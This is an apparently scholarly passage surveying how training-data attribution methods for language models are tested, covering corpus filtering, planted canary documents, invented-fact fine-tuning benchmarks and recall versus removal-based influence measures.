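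A model passed a test item if it preferred the correct phrase to all four corrupted versions, so chance accuracy was 6.25 per cent. Accuracy was about 70 per cent when the training data included the examples and 47 per cent when it did not, so roughly two-thirds of the improvement over chance remained without them. When Misra and Mahowald also removed related constructions such as "a few days is all we need", the models rated the unseen phrases as less likely. Removing an equal amount of other text had much less effect.

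An attribution method scored only on the 2,448 examples would get no credit for finding "a few days is all we need", even though that phrase helps explain how a model can learn the pattern without those examples.

Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) filtered out of a Wikipedia corpus the 15 phenomena that Dai and colleagues later used. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), which presents the same method, reports that filtering had little effect on the models' grammatical judgements. In one case, a model was tested on sentences with a prepositional phrase attached to the subject after seeing none in training.

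Adding evidence has given a less encouraging result. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (Oba, Oseki and colleagues, 2024) inserted invented words into training sentences. Models learned how to use a new word from direct examples, such as the word followed by "loves herself", but not from sentences that required them to infer the pattern. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that models in the filtering studies may sometimes have relied on words that still appeared close together in the remaining text. Dai and colleagues' results favour a structural explanation but don't rule out reliance on nearby words for every phenomenon.

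Models can also often learn a fact even after every document that names both its subject and its answer is deleted, as Nadkarni and colleagues found with OLMo 2. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Persian. It measures how often a model gets a fact right in Persian but wrong in English, which transfer from English is unlikely to explain. Removing Persian sentences that named both the subject and the answer gave a score of 30.1 per cent. Removing all Persian sentences that named the subject lowered it to 24.4 per cent, close to the English base model's 24.1 per cent. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text hardly changed accuracy.

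In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) made a more drastic intervention, replacing the names of people, places and other entities with labels such as PERSON184 before pretraining. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, accuracy on one set of factual questions asked without supporting text fell from 33.8 to 3.7 per cent.

This result shows that names are essential to the usual way of learning and recalling facts, but it overstates how much knowledge the filter removed. Cohen and colleagues describe also anonymising the questions, and a model cannot give PERSON184's birthplace even if it has learned something about the real person. About 10 to 13 per cent of the names also escaped the filter. The intervention affects nearly every fact at once, so there is no particular set of documents for an attribution method to find.

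The practical solution is to check each fact after retraining. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) studies how to remove Wikipedia articles from a model's knowledge. It divides the facts specific to an article into "unique" facts, which the retrained model can no longer predict, and "inferred" facts, which it can still work out from other text. Only the unique facts are a clear target for attribution, but limiting the test to them makes it less representative of what models know.

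### What a filter can isolate

Sindlinger and colleagues require a property that a filter can recognise and that the model must learn from specific examples rather than from combinations of other text. Reflexives are easy to recognise because there are only a few such words, and a word search finds nearly all of their uses. Sentence structure is harder to recognise. When the researchers checked 100 candidate sentences per phenomenon by hand, the quantifier filter had found 78 per cent of the real examples, and 93 per cent of the sentences it selected were correct. For question word order, both figures were 62 per cent.

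These errors affect both halves of the test. Missed examples stay in the filtered corpus, where the second model can learn from them, which may partly explain why accuracy on quantifiers stayed at 91 per cent. If an attribution method ranks a missed example highly, the test counts that as an error, and it counts a high rank for a wrongly removed sentence as a success.

Even a good filter may leave enough text to teach a common fact. In the earlier example of 1,000 pages stating the same fact, the query loss was $1+4e^{-n/20}$ when $n$ pages remained. Undoing half of what the model learned means raising the loss to 3, which requires

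$$n=20\ln 2\approx 14.$$

The filter would have to catch 986 of the 1,000 pages. A filter that caught 95 per cent would leave 50 pages and raise the loss by only 0.33.

Experimenters can estimate how much the missed examples matter. Misra and Mahowald's final check found 17 of 18 examples, but they also tested a much worse case, in which a filter missed 300. They simulated this by treating a wrong word order as the construction under test and replacing 300 of the real phrases (about 12 per cent) with the wrong version. They did this in two separate experiments, each with a different wrong order, and their conclusions did not change.

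A filter for a fact also removes a lot of text that doesn't state it. Nadkarni and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether each document that matched a question contained enough information to answer it. GPT-5 judged that 10 to 61 per cent did, depending on the question set and search method. Human ratings of a smaller sample agreed moderately with GPT-5's.

Editing is sometimes more precise than deletion because the rest of each document stays in the corpus. In another experiment, Nadkarni and colleagues found documents mentioning professions for which a model showed gender bias and swapped the gender of the pronouns. Retraining on the edited text reduced the bias. An attribution test could use the same design and check whether attribution finds the edited documents.

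The choice of test sentences can also mislead. A standard set of negative polarity tests compares "Many skateboards also roll" with "Many skateboards ever roll". A model trained on text without "ever" will assign the second sentence a lower probability because the word is unfamiliar, so filtering can make the model look better at grammar. On the full standard set, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 39.0 to 51.5 per cent after filtering. Sindlinger and colleagues used 100 other sentence pairs for their main results.

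The removal test works best on narrow properties. No word search or parser can identify all the text that helps a model with broad abilities such as adding numbers, writing clearly or presenting both sides of an argument, and much of that text probably helps in combination. Success on narrow properties may not carry over to the broad behaviours that people often want to explain.

### What open recipes make possible

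An open recipe halves the basic cost of this test because the released model can serve as the full model. For Olmo 3 7B, one filtered run would cost about 430,000 dollars. That run could test several properties at once, as in the experiment with BEAR facts, if removing the text for one did not affect the others. Dai and colleagues found small effects across phenomena, which suggests that this would often work, although related phenomena affected each other more.

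A second run on the unfiltered corpus would double the compute needed but show how many answers change by chance. Searching the corpus for words would be feasible, but filtering by sentence structure would take more work. Sindlinger and colleagues have released a parsed corpus of 10 billion tokens, and the Olmo 3 7B corpus is nearly 600 times as large.

With released checkpoints, researchers can repeat only part of the training, which takes less compute. They then have to remove the text before the model learns the property. Nadkarni and colleagues studied the early part of training and found that by step 3,000 the 7B model could already answer at least 80 per cent of the items it would learn in that period. Starting from a later checkpoint would leave most of that knowledge in place, and even an early checkpoint may contain some knowledge from documents the filter can no longer remove.

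## Planting marked documents in a pretraining run

No filter is guaranteed to remove every page that states a fact, but experimenters can avoid this problem by writing the text themselves. They add a distinctive document, called a canary, to the training data and measure its effect. The canary contains something the model could not have learned elsewhere, such as a random code or the details of an invented person. If the finished model predicts those details much better than chance, it learned them from the planted copies.

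### Writing, repeating and placing canaries

A typical canary combines an ordinary-looking context with a random secret. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) used a template to write biographies of fictional people, each with a birthplace, a university, an email address and a random identification number. They also planted real text, including book passages, court cases and benchmark questions. Real text may already be in the corpus, so they searched for overlaps and removed 7,540 matching training documents.

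A single copy usually has little effect, so experimenters plant some canaries many times. Wei and colleagues used 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. They inserted each copy between two documents in an existing training sequence, then trimmed the sequence to its original length so that all the other sequences kept their places in the training order.

The experimenters choose at random which canaries to include. Otherwise, the comparison would mix the effect of training on a text with differences between the texts. Software licences, for example, appear very often on the web and are also easy to predict, so a model's low loss on one could come from training on it or from its predictability. Wei and colleagues describe a benchmark with this flaw. It tested whether methods could identify the Wikipedia articles a model had trained on, but the articles it hadn't trained on were all newer, so dates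 alone could separate the two groups.

If the canaries to include are chosen at random, the excluded ones should be about as hard to predict, so their average loss estimates what the included canaries' loss would have been without planting. Both groups are tested on the same model, so seed noise that affects all the canaries equally cancels out when their losses are compared. One training run can therefore give average effects for many groups of documents, although it doesn't show how much those effects would change with another seed.

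### Two open sets of models

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments in a single pretraining run. They retrained OLMo 2 1B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens, using the same starting parameters as the original run and the same batches except where they had replaced text. The experiments changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8 per cent of the data, and involved canaries, leaked benchmark questions, hidden triggers for bad behaviour, mathematics problems and invented facts, among other things. Bordt and Pawelczyk report results for eight of the ten. They also trained models with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters on the same modified data.

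The main run took 15 days on eight H100 processors, which would cost about $5,800 at $2 per processor-hour. The final validation loss was 2.6100, compared with 2.6088 for the model trained without the experiments, so developers could probably include experiments like these in a model they plan to release.

Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies that had used separate runs, and all five reached the same broad conclusions as those studies. For instance, leaking the answers to benchmark questions four times raised accuracy on those questions by about one percentage point, and leaking them 144 times raised it by 19. This is good evidence that experiments can share a run, although Bordt and Pawelczyk were checking for the same patterns, not identical numbers.

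Hubble is a set of open models that come in pairs. Each pair has a standard model and a perturbed model, whose training data also includes the planted text. The eight core models form one pair for each combination of size (one or eight billion parameters) and training length (100 or 500 billion tokens). The planted text totals 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08 per cent of the smaller corpus. The standard model's loss on the same canary provides a second baseline, because that model was not trained on it.

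### What 1,000 canaries can measure

Suppose an experimenter writes 1,000 canaries, randomly chooses 500 to include, and assigns 125 each to 1, 4, 16 and 64 copies. That makes 10,625 insertions. If each canary is 100 tokens long, they add up to about one token in 5.6 million of the Olmo 3 7B training data. The estimated effect of planting $r$ copies is

$$\hat\tau_r=\bar L_0-\bar L_r,$$

where $\bar L_0$ is the average loss on the secrets of the 500 excluded canaries and $\bar L_r$ is the average for the 125 with $r$ copies. If losses vary between canaries with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error is

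$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{500}+\frac{1}{125}}=0.1\,\sigma.$$

The Hubble results suggest which effects this design could detect. Wei and colleagues tested whether they could use a model's loss to identify which texts were in its training data. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen planted text has a lower loss than a randomly chosen excluded one, for the model with eight billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens. Random guessing would give 0.5.

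| Planted text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from little-read books | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.0 |
| Invented biographies | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Benchmark questions (MMLU) | 0.529 | 0.628 | 0.857 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the losses are normally distributed, 0.538 corresponds to a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations. That is 1.3 standard errors in the 1,000-canary design, so this design would probably miss the effect of a single copy. With 1,000 excluded canaries and 1,000 planted once, the same effect would be three standard errors. Four copies of a biography have an effect of about 0.55 standard deviations, which the original design would detect easily.

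A paired model makes the estimates more precise, because subtracting each canary's loss in the standard model removes most of the variation in how hard the texts are to predict. The subtraction also gives an estimated effect for each canary. Neither model trained on the excluded canaries, so the variation in their loss differences shows how noisy these estimates are.

For example, suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10 for excluded canaries and 0.12 for those with four copies. If the noise is the same in both groups, the variance of the real effects is $0.0144-0.0100=0.0044$. The noise ceiling for attribution scores on the four-copy canaries is then $\sqrt{0.0044/0.0144}=0.55$.

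Larger corpora need more copies. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies had less effect in 500 billion tokens than in 100 billion. Sixty-four copies in 500 billion tokens is one every 7.8 billion tokens. Matching that frequency over the Olmo 3 7B run would take about 760 copies.

### When the copies appear

A document's effect can be large or negligible depending on when the model trains on it. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed training from OLMo checkpoints with one and seven billion parameters and injected passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. They injected passages once, ten times word for word, or ten times in paraphrase, with repetitions 100 steps apart. For each passage, they wrote 15 fill-in-the-blank tests and tracked the log-probability of the right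 answers at each step.

Each injection raised the log-probability within a few dozen steps. The gain then faded, with every doubling of the time since the last injection removing about the same share of it. Exact copies produced larger gains than paraphrases, but those gains also faded faster, so the two were at similar levels after 2,000 steps. The larger model gained more from each injection than the smaller one, but later checkpoints gained no more than earlier ones.

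Those experiments cover only a short stretch of training, but six further Hubble models, each with one billion parameters, trained for a complete run of 100 billion tokens. The planted text was confined to one part of the run. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them. When they all came in the last quarter, it memorised more than when they were spread throughout.

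Late placement does not always help, because the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, usually falls during training. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, studied this at OpenAI by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on messages from bank customers. Each of 64 canaries contained a four-digit code and appeared eight times. They measured exposure, which depends on the rank $r$ of the true code among all 10,000 possibilities:

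$$\text{exposure}=\log_2 10{,}000-\log_2 r.$$

A code halfway down the ranking has an exposure of 1, and a code at the top has an exposure of 13.3. With a constant learning rate, median exposure was 3.7 when the copies came in the first fifth of training and 13.3 when they came in the last fifth. With a falling learning rate, it was 8.8 for early copies and 1.3 for late ones. The learning rate for the Hubble models also fell, but only to a tenth of its peak, which may be why late copies still had more effect in those models.

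### How wording changes what the model memorises

Bordt and Pawelczyk added different kinds of secret to ordinary conversations, with 4,000 conversations per condition. Rare tokens were the easiest to detect and left some trace even after one or four copies. Random tokens, and tokens to which a language model assigned low probability, left a substantial trace only after 16 copies. Conversations planted once without a secret were not detectable from their loss.

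However, models do not always memorise the most unusual text best. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on the Enron emails, a public collection of company correspondence. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Their canaries were emails written by a language model with extra randomness in its choice of words. These odd but mostly readable emails were easier to detect and extract than canaries from earlier work, including random tokens and repeated pairs of rare tokens. With more trainable parameters, memorisation peaked at a higher level of randomness.

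Where the secret appears within a canary also matters. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' experiment, the model had to include a code in its reply to a customer. If the customer's message also contained the code during training, the model learned to copy it from there. When the code was then hidden from the message for testing, median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 repetitions. If the code was blanked out of the message during training, exposure reached the maximum by 16 repetitions. A pretraining canary could have a similar problem if its secret appears twice, because the model can predict the second occurrence by copying the first.

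An attribution method could do well on canaries made of rare tokens only because those tokens produce unusual gradients, then fail on a biography made of common words. It is therefore better to plant several types of canary, with a separate random draw within each type.

### Whether planted documents affect one another

Many experiments can share one run only if they don't change each other's results. Bordt and Pawelczyk call experiments independent if each outcome has the same distribution regardless of which other experiments are in the run. They check for dependence before pretraining by training an existing checkpoint for another 100 steps, with about 1 per cent of the data coming from one experiment, and then measuring the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeat this for each experiment, and finally insert the data from all of them together.

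To confirm that the method can detect dependence, they tried it on benchmarks that cover similar material. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. They found no significant effects between their own experiments, either at the original size or with OLMo 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. They could not test one experiment this way because it removed text that the checkpoint had already trained on.

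A hundred steps may be too few to reveal slow interactions, and the experiments were designed to cover different subjects. Wei and colleagues trained three one-billion-parameter models, each with only one category of planted text: copyrighted material, private information or test questions. The results matched those of the model with all three. This comparison also provides little evidence about interactions between canaries of the same kind, which are much more alike.

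Schwarzschild and colleagues found large interactions between similar canaries. In GPT-OSS-20B, canaries with four copies had a median exposure of 3.4 when every canary had four copies. In runs that mixed canaries with different numbers of copies, the median for four-copy canaries reached the maximum of 13.3. These runs also differed in their total number of canary examples. However, exposure also rose in a vision-language model when the researchers kept a group of canaries fixed and added others with 8 and 16 copies. The median for canaries planted only once went from 4.1 to 7.0. The model may learn from frequent canaries that a code follows a name, which would make the codes in rarer canaries easier to learn.

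In the 1,000-canary design, some of the apparent effect of a single copy could therefore depend on the canaries with 64 copies. The comparison with excluded canaries would still be fair for that mixture, but the effect might not appear in a different mixture. Schwarzschild and colleagues' 64 canaries made up 2.6 per cent of the training examples even at four copies each. Canaries are a much smaller share of the data in pretraining, so the problem may be smaller there.

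An experimenter could measure these interactions in a single run by dividing the canaries into 20 families, each with its own template. Half the families, chosen at random, would include some canaries with 64 copies. If single-copy canaries had larger effects in those families, the frequent canaries would be the likely cause.

### Scoring an attribution method

Once the effects are known, the experimenter can use the loss on each canary's secret as a query and check where the planted document ranks. The experimenter should separate the results by number of copies, because a document with no measurable effect should not rank high. BM25 will do very well if the query repeats the canary's wording, so paraphrased queries are a better test. Chang and colleagues' probes would be suitable because some repeat a sentence from the passage, others paraphrase it, and others combine information from several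 sentences.

Attribution scores should also rise with the measured effect of planting a canary. We can add up the scores of a canary's copies and compare the total with that effect, but the number of copies alone can produce a good match. A method that gave every copy a score of 1 would have totals of 1, 4, 16 and 64, and would probably rank the four groups correctly without using the model. The comparison therefore needs canaries with the same number of copies but different effects, which might come from planting a random half of them early in training and the rest late.

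Gradient methods that use only the finished model may get this comparison backwards. Suppose the secret is a single token to which the model assigns probability $p$. The gradient is roughly proportional to $1-p$, so before any correction for curvature, a canary's score for its own secret is roughly proportional to $(1-p)^2$. This factor is 0.998 for a forgotten canary with $p=0.001$ and 0.0001 for a memorised one with $p=0.99$. The memorised canary's low score may be accurate for removing one copy, but it badly understates the effect of removing all of them. TrackStar rescales gradients to equal length, which should reduce this problem, as should methods that follow the training run.

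Experimenters can use the excluded canaries to measure false credit. The model cannot have learned these canaries' secrets from any training document, because none contains them. They can add the excluded texts to the pool of candidates and count how often a method ranks one of them first for its own secret. If this happens as often as it does for planted canaries, the method is matching text. An influence function can legitimately give an excluded text a high score as an estimate of what adding it would do, but that score is not evidence that the text influenced this model.

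No published work appears to evaluate attribution methods on Hubble or on Bordt and Pawelczyk's models. Wei and colleagues mention attribution only as a possible tool for future research on memorisation. The closest tests, with planted false facts and leaked mathematics problems, use fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

The models and their training data are public, so compute is not the main obstacle. Planted text appears in 818,000 training sequences, or 1.67 per cent of the smaller Hubble corpus. At the speed of the original training, computing gradients for those sequences would take about 19 hours on one A100 for the smaller model and 127 hours for the larger one. Adding an equal number of untouched sequences would double these times, and most methods would need more time for curvature and storage. The ranks would also need adjusting, because each untouched sequence in the sample would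 represent about 59 in the full corpus.

### How canaries differ from ordinary text

Canaries are rare, distinctive and often memorised, whereas most queries depend on many overlapping documents. A method can reliably find the source of a random code and still be poor at dividing credit among thousands of ordinary pages. Failure on canaries isn't conclusive either, because a method whose scores vanish for memorised text may work better on text the model predicts less confidently. The removal test that Sindlinger and colleagues used has more realistic targets because they are ordinary sentences.

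The Hubble results also show that planted text can have a much weaker effect when a query is less direct. Wei and colleagues planted conversations by users with assigned personalities and interests, without stating those traits outright. When they asked the larger model to choose the right description for a username from ten options, it did little better than chance. When they asked it to choose the right username for a description, it was correct at most 34 per cent of the time, even after 64 copies. Planting benchmark questions seldom improved accuracy on other questions from the same benchmark, so these documents would be of little use for testing how well a method traces general abilities.

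Experimenters can make canaries more like ordinary knowledge by spreading each fact across many different documents. Bordt and Pawelczyk took four of the passages Chang and colleagues had invented and used a language model to paraphrase each one 10,000 times. Every 1,000 training steps, they measured how well the model in training had learned the facts and adjusted the number of paraphrases in the next batches. By the end they had inserted 26 million tokens, about 6.5 million per passage, and the model answered 25 per cent of the test questions correctly.

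Four passages are too few to test an attribution method, and none were held out as a baseline. A larger version could invent 100 subjects and plant documents about a random half of them. At the same rate, this would take 325 million tokens, or 0.15 per cent of the corpus. An attribution method would have to find thousands of differently worded documents, each with a small effect. But the rest of the corpus would still contain nothing about those subjects, which is seldom true of real facts.

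## Teaching invented facts and tracing them back

Bordt and Pawelczyk needed two weeks on eight processors to pretrain a model with only 1.5 billion parameters on planted text. Most researchers who want to know the source of a model's answers in advance therefore fine-tune an existing model. They teach it a set of facts, ask about one, and check whether an attribution method ranks the training documents that state that fact above the rest.

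### Recall and reciprocal rank

Let $P_q$ be the documents that state the fact behind query $q$, and let $r_q$ be the rank of the first of them in a method's list. The two usual measures are

$$\text{Recall@}k=\frac{|\text{Top}_k(q)\cap P_q|}{|P_q|},\qquad \text{MRR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{1}{r_q}.$$

Recall at $k$ is the share of the supporting documents that reach the top $k$, usually averaged over queries. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) depends only on how high the first supporting document ranks. In this example, each query has three supporting documents:

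| Query | Ranks of the supporting documents | Recall at 3 | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 7 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| B | 1, 40, 90 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The measures rank the two queries differently. The result for B is more useful to someone who wants a single source to read, and the result for A is more useful to someone who wants to delete every source.

The choice of $k$ also matters. If 83 documents state a fact, even a perfect method has a recall at 10 of only 12 per cent. Setting $k$ to the number of supporting documents, $N$, lets a perfect method score 100 per cent. Some benchmarks use the term "recall at 10" for a different measure, the share of queries for which any supporting document reaches the top 10. Figures from different benchmarks are therefore rarely comparable.

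### Stating a fact and teaching it

*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) defines fact tracing as finding the examples that taught a model to make a factual assertion. This definition concerns influence, but the paper's benchmark, like most later ones, scores methods on whether they find examples that state the fact, which anyone can judge by reading them.

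Documents that never state a fact may still influence whether a model learns it, and a document that does state it may have no influence, for instance because the model already knew the fact. Akyürek and colleagues give the example that a model could infer that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence saying he was born in Honolulu. A list of other people's birthplaces might also help, by teaching the model what kind of answer the question needs.

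Invented facts rule out prior knowledge, but they don't show how much each document mattered, or whether documents that don't state the fact helped.

### The first benchmark

Akyürek and colleagues built FTRACE-TREx from encyclopedia abstracts with annotations for the facts in each sentence. They created 1.56 million training examples by hiding the subject or object of a fact, and trained a model to fill the gap. They then queried the model for the same facts using 31,479 template sentences, which had an average of 83 supporting training examples each. To save compute, each attribution method ranked only a small set of candidates that always included the supporting examples.

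BM25 beat both the gradient methods and the methods that compare a model's internal states. Akyürek and colleagues suggest two reasons. The queries share many words with the supporting examples, which favours a word search. The pretrained model may also have been already close to knowing many of the facts, in which case training on the examples left little for a gradient method to detect.

They therefore made a second dataset, FTRACE-Synth, with 5,000 invented entities. Each entity has four names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", so a query and its source can refer to it differently. Attribution methods were much more competitive on this dataset, especially when the wording varied.

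*FASTTRACK* (2024) confirmed that BM25's lead depends on wording. Paraphrasing the FTRACE-TREx queries greatly lowered BM25's precision and recall. TracIn missed examples that supported a fact but posed the question differently, probably because examples with the same hidden word have similar gradients whatever fact they state.

### Repetition and distractors

Later benchmarks disagree about whether BM25 or gradient methods are better, and they differ in too many ways to show why. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* introduces the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), which separately varies the number of facts, the number of documents per fact and the presence of distractors. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on two kinds of invented knowledge.

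In the function task, each fact is a function that always returns the same value. The function and the value have tokens the model has never encountered. A language model wrote the training documents in seven styles, including tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. The queries have the form "The output of f(67) is", and the documents never use that phrase or the numbers in the queries.

In the routing task, each fact is a rule that sends a type of object to one of two queues, Cedar or Birch, depending on one of its four properties. For instance, luggage might go to Birch if it has a red strap. The queries use new nouns and new combinations of properties, so the model has to apply the rule.

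The table gives recall at $N$ for 50 functions, averaged over three training runs. A random ranking would score 0.02 in every column.

| Method | 1 document per fact | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK with less compression | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
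| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Much of TRAK's collapse comes from compression. The standard version reduces each gradient to 4,000 numbers. With 50 documents per fact, keeping about 127,000 raised recall from 0.07 to 0.51. The columns also differ in the number of passes over the data, not just in documents per fact. Every model trained for about 1,000 steps, which meant 200 passes with one document per fact and only four with 50.

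The distractors are single lines such as "The output of g(12) is", followed by the same value that f returns. They match the query's wording and answer but concern a different function. With one distractor for every fact document, TRAK's recall was at most 0.01 and EK-FAC's averaged 0.06. BM25 still averaged 0.96 because the function's name appears only in the right documents. Ranking the distractors highly looks like a mistake here, because models trained without them answered every question correctly once they had at least five documents per fact, so the distractors weren't needed to learn the answers.

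The routing task was harder for gradient methods. EK-FAC averaged 0.19 and no other gradient method exceeded 0.10, while BM25 scored 1.00. The number of facts usually mattered less, but on the function task with 10 documents per fact, EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.67 to 0.22 as the number of functions rose from 50 to 100.

### Why the loss hides the answer

These failures partly come from the loss that gradient methods use to score documents. If the model gives the correct token a probability of $p$, the usual cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$. An alternative is the negative log-odds, $-\log[p/(1-p)]$. Their gradients are

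$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}}=-\frac{\nabla p}{p},\qquad \nabla L_{\text{LO}}=-\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)},$$

and therefore

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{LO}}.$$

The factor $1-p$, which gives memorised canaries low scores, also changes how much each token counts within a document. Suppose the model now predicts a function's value in a document with probability 0.999, and each of the document's many ordinary words with probability 0.5. If their log-odds gradients are the same size, the value has 1/500 of the weight of an ordinary word in the cross-entropy gradient, so the token that carries the fact hardly affects the document's score.

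On the query side, the same factor does not change the ranking when the answer is one token, because it multiplies every document's score by the same number.

The researchers switched to log-odds gradients for the documents and scored each document by the average of its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of all its tokens. TRAK already uses log-odds internally but then multiplies by $1-p$ to return to cross-entropy, so they dropped that factor. The standard version of TRAK doesn't score single tokens, so it could not use the top-ten average. The table gives recall before and after these changes, averaged over different numbers of documents per fact.

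| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Routing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| Gradient product | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| LoGRA | 0.08 → 0.92 | 0.00 → 0.74 | 0.06 → 0.18 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |
| TRAK | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.00 → 0.24 | 0.03 → 0.03 |

The gradient product, which multiplies the query's gradient by the document's, improves most. Without distractors, nearly all of its improvement comes from changing the loss. Document length also matters when there are distractors. Averaging over all tokens dilutes the score of a fact document, which has about 240 tokens, compared with about 12 for a distractor. Summing the log-odds scores instead of averaging them raised the gradient product's recall from 0.05 to 0.85.

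Better retrieval doesn't necessarily mean a better estimate of influence. A memorised document's low score can accurately estimate the effect of a small change in its weight. Without the $1-p$ factor, the score no longer estimates that effect. It may still identify documents that mattered earlier in training, when the model assigned their contents a lower probability, but only retraining can test that.

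### When the labelled documents are not the ones that matter

The researchers tested the change on FTRACE-TREx. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, and chose 50 facts that it had learned during fine-tuning. These facts had 11,522 supporting examples. For each method, the researchers removed the same number of examples, chosen by that method, and retrained the model. Each removal took out about 0.7 per cent of the training set. Models retrained without any removal answered 86 per cent of the 50 questions correctly, and the table shows the drop from that level in percentage points. Most figures are averages over eight seeds, but those for BM25 and the labelled examples use three.

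| Examples removed | Share of supporting examples removed | Drop on the 50 facts | Drop on other facts of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labelled supporting examples | 100% | 9 | 1 |
| BM25's choice | 76% | 15 | 2 |
| TRAK's choice | 13% | 8 | 4 |
| TRAK's choice with log-odds | 24% | 40 | 12 |
| EK-FAC's choice | 17% | 30 | 11 |
| EK-FAC's choice with both changes | 28% | 46 | 14 |

Removing every example labelled as stating the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points, so the retrained models still answered about 77 per cent of the questions correctly. Removing the examples selected by EK-FAC with both changes lowered accuracy five times as much, although they included barely a quarter of the labelled examples. A benchmark that scored only retrieval would therefore rank BM25 far above this version of EK-FAC. Park and colleagues had found the same pattern on this dataset, where BM25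 was better at retrieval but removing the examples TRAK selected lowered accuracy more.

The supporting examples may have mattered little because the pretrained model could already partly predict the facts, or because unlabelled examples also implied them. Some of the damage from removing the gradient methods' choices was not specific to the 50 facts. Removing EK-FAC's choices also lowered accuracy by 14 points on other facts with the same relation, such as other people's birthplaces, so those choices evidently included examples that trained the model to answer that kind of question. Accuracy on facts with other relations changed by at most 4 points, so the model had not simply become worse overall.

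Invented facts should reduce the problem of prior knowledge, but CATT does not include a removal test on its own tasks. Quirke and colleagues offer another synthetic fact test for models that are too large to retrain many times, and they measure performance with recall and mean reciprocal rank (MRR). A high score on either benchmark shows that a method retrieves the right text, but a separate test is needed to show whether it also predicts the effect of removing that text.

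### Facts, unsafe examples and data selection

*DATE-LM* tries to make support and influence agree by using false facts. The researchers chose 20 pairs of entities, such as Italy and Canada. In half of the training examples whose answer was the first entity, they replaced that entity with the second. The queries were test questions on which the fine-tuned model consistently gave the false answer, and the task was to find the corrupted training examples with the same substitution.

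These examples don't usually state the fact in question. A model that learned that an Italian cheese comes from Canada may answer that Pietro Ferrero, an Italian, died in Canada. The test is therefore more about where the model learned to make a substitution, such as Canada for Italy, than about where it learned a particular fact.

Breaking the match between words removed BM25's advantage. On Pythia-1B, its recall at 50 was 0.31, compared with 0.50 for LESS and 0.47 for EK-FAC. On Llama 3.1 8B, BM25 again scored 0.31. Representation similarity, which compares the model's internal states on two texts, tied with the best gradient method at 0.63. On average, about 60 corrupted examples share each substitution, more than the 50 results counted, so even a perfect method would probably score below 1.

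Methods with almost equal recall can still choose examples with very different effects. GradSim and representation similarity had almost identical recall and MRR, but in the removal test, Llama 3.1 8B gave the false answer to 1 per cent of the queries when retrained without the examples GradSim chose, and to 20 per cent when retrained without those representation similarity chose. These figures average over repeated answers, not repeated training runs, so seed noise could explain some of the difference.

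The researchers also ran a small version of FTRACE, where the gap between retrieval and influence was even wider. On Llama 3.1 8B, BM25's recall at 50 was 0.87 and LESS's was 0.04. Yet the model answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly after retraining without BM25's top 10 examples, and 29 per cent after retraining without LESS's. LESS found almost none of the supporting examples, so its removals may have damaged the model's general ability to answer such questions. Testing the retrained models on unrelated facts would help to settle this.

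The same split appears in *DATE-LM*'s task on unsafe training data. The researchers hid fewer than 100 toxic or otherwise unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and scored methods on how well they ranked the unsafe examples first, with 1 as a perfect score. WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe text, averaged 0.83, while LESS averaged 0.63 to 0.70, depending on the model. But in all nine comparisons, models retrained without LESS's top 30 examples gave fewer fully unsafe answers than models retrained without WildGuard's top 30.

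However, style easily misled the attribution methods. When the researchers added examples of a model refusing harmful requests, which are safe but resemble unsafe examples, LESS's score on Llama 3.2 1B fell from 0.70 to 0.48, and representation similarity's score on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.99 to 0.59. WildGuard's score barely changed.

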